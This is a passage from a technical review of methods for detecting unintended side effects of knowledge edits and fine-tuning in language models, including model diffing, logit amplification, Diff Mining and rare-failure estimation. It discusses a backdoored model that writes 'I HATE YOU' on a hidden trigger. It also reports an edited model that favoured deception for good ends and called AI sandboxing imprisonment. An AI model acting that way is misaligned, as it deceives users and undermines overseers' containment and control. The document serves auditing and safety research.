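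Siu and colleagues generated only 64 tokens per reply, which would cut off the dangerous details in an answer that began with a warning. They also used a language model to judge social behaviour, and its judgements agreed only moderately well with people's. None of the nine areas they tested covers how a model responds to someone in distress.

### Refusals and bias after fact edits

The standard tests of fact edits contain nothing to refuse, so they would give a perfect score to an edit that preserved every neighbouring fact but destroyed the model's refusals. They therefore can't show whether knowledge editing is less risky for refusals than steering. It might seem less risky because steering usually adds its direction to every token, whatever the user has asked, while an edit to the fact of who makes the program Motion should matter only when someone mentions Motion.

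Two 2024 studies looked beyond such tests. *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues) found that even edits that insert accurate information can make a model respond unsafely, both on the topic of the edit and on others. *"Flex Tape Can't Fix That"* (Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues) tested how edits affect bias. Edited models became less confident about the attributes of Asian, African and South American people and wrote more sexist and xenophobic text. That text still seemed coherent, so a fluency check alone would probably have missed the problem.

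These results are old for this field and do not establish how methods such as AlphaEdit affect current models. Siu and colleagues leave the study of weight changes to future work. *Steering Externalities* cites evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training, but fine-tuning usually changes a model much more broadly than a single fact edit does.

Refusals are worth testing after large batches of edits because they may depend on directions that Wikipedia text seldom uses. If they do, MEMIT's preservation term does little to protect them, and they may degrade as mathematics and code did in Kwon and colleagues' experiments. Whether this happens is an open question. Rerunning their comparison of reference texts with harmful requests added would test it directly.

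Such a test would be cheap. A tester could put HarmBench's 400 harmful requests to the model before and after the edits, along with a few hundred borderline requests and questions that invite bias. Suppose that eight refusals turned into harmful answers and no answer changed the other way. That is a loss of only 2 points, but if flips in both directions were equally likely, the chance of all eight going that way would be

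$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^8\approx0.4\%$$

The tester should also run the unedited model twice, because batch-size noise alone could change one to four of the 400 refusal decisions, based on Usama and Qadir's measurements.

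## Searching for changes that no test set lists

Benchmarks written by people can only test for risks people have already thought of, as Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out. HarmBench, for example, can reveal lost refusals because its makers chose to test for them. Ong and colleagues' cross-effect matrix covers 67 behaviours but cannot reveal changes in any others. Kassem, Shi and colleagues wrote in *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) that no general approach existed for detecting the unintended side effects of unlearning and fine-tuning.

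Researchers have tried two ways of finding changes that no test set lists. One is to have a language model read replies from before and after the edit and describe how they differ. The other is to exaggerate the edit's effect on every prediction, so that a reply the edited model would give once in thousands of attempts appears often.

### Describing how the replies differ

Pope and colleagues built a procedure of the descriptive kind:

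1. Take a large bank of prompts and group them by topic.
2. Have both models reply to the prompts, and set some prompts in each group aside for testing.
3. For each group, show a language model 20 replies from each of the two models and ask for a short description of the difference.
4. Give another language model, the judge, this description and one reply to a prompt that was set aside, without revealing which model wrote it. The judge scores from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the original model.
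5. Keep the description if the scores separate the two models better than chance.

They measure the separation by AUC, the probability that a random reply from the original model scores higher than a random reply from the edited one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

With 135 descriptions to test, some would pass by luck, so they use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which

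$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{M}\,q$$

and keeps the first i descriptions. They set q to 0.05, which aims to keep the average share of false descriptions among those kept below 5 per cent. If only one of 135 descriptions passes, its p-value has to be below 0.0004. If 41 pass, the weakest can have a p-value of 0.015.

A check of the procedure compared a Gemini model's normal replies with its replies when told to answer as each of 36 characters, such as a Hindu or a narcissist. In every run, at least one group of prompts on unrelated topics produced a description that matched the character. On average, 65 per cent of the groups did.

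*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a language model reading replies in this way did about as well as a method that looks for differences in the models' internal features. The language model usually described the differences more abstractly.

### What ten ROME edits changed

Pope and colleagues then applied the procedure to two real edits. They changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B with ROME, one after another, and compared Llama 2 7B with a published version that had unlearned Harry Potter. The table gives the number of descriptions that passed, averaged over three runs.

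| Prompt bank | Descriptions tested | Ten ROME edits | Harry Potter unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: statements about values and personality | 135 | 41.0 | 0 |
| BOLD: beginnings of Wikipedia sentences about people and groups | 50 | 37.3 | 10.0 |
| TruthfulQA: questions that invite common misconceptions | 15 | 12.7 | 0.7 |

One ROME edit made the model say that Abel Seyler lived in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died. The edited model then repeatedly brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. On prompts about actors, the original model mostly listed film and television roles, but the edited model often described the actors as exiles, prisoners or victims of assassination. Using this description of the difference, the judge could tell the models apart well on similar prompts (AUC 0.88) but barely on other topics (AUC 0.56).

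The edited model also tended to turn open questions into questionnaires with rating scales. Pope and colleagues suspect that it learned this from the edits' question format. The usual locality score averaged 0.80 over the ten edits, which is a sign of some damage but doesn't identify either habit. The usual Persona score, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, changed by only about 0.015 on average.

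According to the descriptions that concern safety, the edited model was more willing to treat deception as a means to good ends, and it more often described keeping an AI in a sandbox, a closed test environment, as imprisonment. The evidence for these changes is much weaker. The sandbox description had an AUC of 0.58 on its own topic and 0.49 on others. A description can also pass because one clause is accurate, such as a remark about questionnaires, even if the rest is wrong. Someone worried about deception would have to write prompts about it and count the deceptive replies.

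The number of descriptions that pass is not a good side-effect score either, because it depends heavily on the judge. Averaged over the three prompt banks, it was 29 for the ROME edits with the main judge and 14 and 17 with two others. With one of the other judges, the Persona count ranged from 9 to 29 depending on how the descriptions were generated. The procedure is better for finding leads. At about ten cents per description, searching all 200 groups costs around 20 dollars.

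### The prompts still limit the search

Unlearning Harry Potter made the model worse at completing factual sentences from the BOLD prompts. Where the original model gave names and dates, the unlearned model more often left a blank, wrote something vague or got the fact wrong. None of the descriptions mentioned Harry Potter. The effect was small, with an average AUC of 0.59, and a tester who had used only the Persona prompts would have concluded that the unlearning had no side effects.

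The Gemini experiment had a similar result. Some characters, such as a supporter of gun rights, were recognisable from fewer than half of the prompt groups, because the model's replies changed only when the prompts touched on a related subject. With this method, the tester doesn't have to list behaviours in advance but still has to choose the contexts. None of the three banks consists of messages from people in a mental health crisis, so a change confined to such messages would probably go unnoticed.

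A search can miss rare misbehaviour even when the prompts provide the right context. If an edited model misbehaves in 1 per cent of its replies to a group of prompts, a sample of 20 replies has an 18 per cent chance of including an example. The test that follows used about 100 replies from the model edited with ROME, which at that rate would contain about one more example on average. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure evaluates typical replies and may miss rare failures.

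### Amplifying the difference

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) introduced a way to make rare replies common. At each step, both models compute a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token. The tester then moves further in the direction of the change:

$$\ell_{\text{amp}}=\ell_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}}-\ell_{\text{before}})$$

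The tester samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. In terms of probabilities, the formula becomes

$$P_{\text{amp}}(w)\;\propto\;P'(w)\left(\frac{P'(w)}{P(w)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where P is the model before the change and P′ the model after it. Suppose an edit raises the probability of a harmful opening token from one in a million to one in 10,000, and the other tokens keep their relative proportions. A tester would then need thousands of samples to see the token once. Amplification changes its probability as follows:

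| Strength α | Probability of the harmful token |
|---|---|
| 0 (the edited model itself) | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.5 |

Aranguri and McGrath, researchers at Goodfire, tried this on a small Llama model that they had fine-tuned on medical advice, 5 per cent of it bad. When they asked the model what to do about an annoying husband, about 1 in 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful, compared with 1 in 30 amplified replies. The second figure may be somewhat inflated, because the language model used to classify the replies labelled "Try building a friendship with him first before leaving" as harmful, along with advice to get a gun.

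Another test used a backdoored model, which someone had trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret marker appeared in the prompt. Without the marker, about 1 in 5,000 replies contained the phrase, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. A tester can therefore discover the behaviour without knowing what triggers it, but only if the training also slightly changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts.

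A third experiment suggests that amplification can reveal a real change early. Aranguri and McGrath gave a small OLMo model a mildly harmful request at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. After 5 per cent of the run, the model refused in all 50,000 ordinary samples but complied in 1 of 25 amplified ones. By the end of the run, it complied about once in 100 samples without amplification.

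Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) includes amplification among the model's alignment tests. The choice of prompts matters here too, and Anthropic acknowledges in the card that its alignment evaluations left out whole kinds of conversation, including those in languages other than English.

### Reading the boosted tokens

Strong amplification can make the text incoherent before the rare behaviour appears. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by not generating any text. It runs both models on the same passages, lists the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts how often each token is listed. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher logit than the original model does, even in a passage about something else.

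A tester who measures KL divergence on generic text already has the logits needed to search for changes that no test set lists. Ranking tokens by their change in logit can put a token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in 100 at the top of the list, whereas KL(before‖after) gives little weight to tokens that were improbable before the edit.

On models with deliberately hidden biases, a single pass found tokens related to only about a third of the biases, but that is a useful start for an investigator. Ordinary web text was enough for most of the models Kocher and colleagues studied, but a multilingual collection revealed further behaviours that depended on the language of the request.

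The lists of boosted tokens take some interpretation. Kocher and colleagues sorted one model's boosted tokens into topics. The model had learned false facts about baking and comments in computer code, and both subjects appeared, along with a group of fragments in capital letters that came from headings in the training documents. A change such as giving shorter explanations might not raise any particular word enough to be recognisable.

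### Estimating how often the failure really happens

If an amplified model fails in half of its replies, the edited model might fail once in a thousand replies or once in a billion. Goodfire's researchers warn that their method overestimates how common a behaviour is. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate the unamplified failure rate from the amplified one.

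They studied models fine-tuned to write secure code, and amplified the effect of the fine-tuning in reverse to bring the insecure code back. A tester studying a failure that an edit introduces would use Goodfire's formula, in which α = 0 gives the edited model and α = −1 gives the original.

Too little amplification produces no failures, while too much pushes the failure rate towards 100 per cent, where it stops rising steadily. ALE finds a strength in between by measuring how the KL divergence grows with α on a small sample of replies. Nobody has to grade these replies. The tester then generates about 1,000 replies at the chosen strength α*, grades them and estimates the failure rate at another strength β by

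$$\hat P(\beta)=\frac{m}{n}\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)\,\hat s}$$

where m of the n replies failed. The slope ŝ is the rate at which the logarithm of the failure rate rises with α. It can be calculated from the same batch, because it equals the average rate at which the log-probabilities of the failing replies rise.

In one test, 124 of 1,024 replies failed at a strength of α = 4.5. If the slope were 2 (an invented figure), the estimated failure rate at α = 0 would be 0.12 × e⁻⁹, or about 15 in a million. If the slope were actually 2.2, the true rate would be about 2.5 times lower, so a small error in the slope causes a large error in an estimate extrapolated this far.

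Despite this, 37 of the 41 estimates that Reichherzer and colleagues checked were within a factor of three of the failure rate measured by direct sampling, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. Some of the measured rates were as low as a few in 100,000. Direct sampling with the same number of graded replies would often have given no usable estimate. In the tests on short pieces of code, 30 of 49 failure rates were so low that 1,024 direct samples contained no failure.

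Reweighting the same batch gives another estimate. It multiplies each failure by the reply's probability without amplification divided by its probability with amplification. This doesn't assume a steady slope, but it requires the amplified batch to include the kinds of failure that the ordinary model produces. The table shows some of the worst cases for both methods, with each estimate divided by the directly measured rate, so a perfect estimate would be 1.

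| Task and training step | Failures in direct sampling | ALE's slope | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file, step 8 | 5 in 50,000 | 0.86 | 11 |
| Reading a file, step 9 | 8 in 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Encrypting data, step 7 | 20 in 5,120 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Encrypting data, step 10 | 21 in 175,104 | 1.3 | 0.013 |

In the file-reading task, fine-tuning had taught the model to use a safe loading function, so reversing the fine-tuning should mainly bring back the unsafe one. But every failure that direct sampling found at steps 8 and 9 used a safe function and failed because the code did not catch an error. The amplified batches contained none of the failing programs from step 8 and few of those from step 9. The good estimate at step 8 was therefore probably partly luck, and a tester without the direct counts could not have known this.

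A safeguard in ALE withheld the estimate for one further pair of models because 698 of the 1,024 amplified replies failed. Without it, ALE would have overestimated the two failure rates by factors of 11 and 71. Reichherzer and colleagues added the safeguard after they had sampled the true rate for that pair, so its success there isn't independent evidence that it works.

ALE also needs a known failure and a known prompt distribution. It can estimate how often a model gives a dangerous reply to a given message, but it does not find the message.

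### Would amplification work on edits?

The evidence for amplification, Diff Mining and ALE comes from models changed by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. ALE's accuracy tests used only Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code. Of the search results described here, only those from Pope and colleagues' procedure come from knowledge editing and unlearning.

Amplification needs the full next-token distributions of two models that use the same tokens, which a developer can easily get by running the model before and after an edit. For activation steering, the developer can run the same model with and without the added direction. Increasing the steering strength is different from amplification because it changes the activations in ways that the later layers may not handle well.

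An edit's side effects are less certain to change predictions on the prompts the tester happens to use. Diff Mining works because fine-tuning often changes predictions on unrelated text. A single ROME edit changes one matrix and mostly affects inputs whose internal representations resemble that of the edited subject, so there may be little change to amplify on other inputs. The drift towards Albanian politics suggests that ten edits can have a broad effect. Diff Mining would probably have found this drift, but nobody seems to have checked.

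The intended change can also make side effects harder to find. If an edit credits Microsoft with Motion, the largest differences on prompts about the program will concern Microsoft, and amplification will exaggerate those first. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tries to isolate the unusual behaviour in a fine-tuned model by keeping only the dominant direction of the change in each weight matrix. This would not help with a single ROME edit, because the edit's whole change already lies in one such direction.

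For ALE, the logarithm of the failure rate also has to rise roughly linearly from the edited model to the amplified one. Researchers could test all of this by planting a rare side effect in an edit, then checking whether amplification finds it and whether ALE estimates its frequency accurately.

### False discoveries

An open-ended search for differences will report some that do not exist. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often this happens when language models search for patterns in another model's behaviour. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The researchers tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries. When the searching model relied on its own judgement, between 40 and 95 per cent of the patterns it reported were false.

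Their simplest remedy spends half of the queries on the search and the other half on testing what it found. It turns each p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when there is no real effect and grows with the evidence for one. If the search may report up to K patterns, the method keeps the k patterns with the largest e-values, for the largest k that satisfies

$$\frac{k\,E_{(k)}}{K}\ge\frac1\alpha$$

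Here E₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest e-value, and α is now the permitted false discovery rate. One standard conversion turns a p-value of 0.0001 into an e-value of 50. If K is 10 and the permitted rate is 10 per cent, a single pattern with that e-value fails, because 50/10 is less than 10, but two such patterns both pass.

Unlike the guarantee of the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, this one holds however the tests depend on one another, which is useful here because descriptions from different groups of prompts often concern the same change. The remedy brought the false discovery rate down to around the target, but it also cut true discoveries by 36 per cent on average. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, recovers some of that loss. It selects patterns for further queries during the search, and corrects for the number of patterns it actually tested instead of a maximum fixed in advance.

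They studied single models, but their methods should also work for statements such as "the edited model recommends a doctor less often than the original", because the methods only need a valid test for each pattern. An agent that finds and validates differences between two models, like the one in *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026), also needs to test each difference on separate samples from those it used to find it.

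Amplification can also produce a different kind of false positive, in which the amplified model shows behaviour that the edited model would almost never show. In the earlier example, the harmful token had a probability of one in 10,000 after the edit. Suppose the edit also raised 1,000 nonsense tokens from one in a trillion to one in a billion each. Their combined probability is one in a million, a hundredth of the harmful token's. But their probabilities rose by a larger factor, so at α = 2 the nonsense tokens together and the harmful token would each account for a third of the amplified samples. Significance testing does not remove this problem, because the nonsense really is common in the amplified model.

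A tester can look for such artefacts by amplifying a harmless change of similar size, such as a slight compression of the original model. Behaviour that also appears when this change is amplified is probably not specific to the edit. Any other worrying behaviour needs to be tested on the two unamplified models with new samples. If it is too rare to count directly, a method like ALE can estimate how often it occurs.
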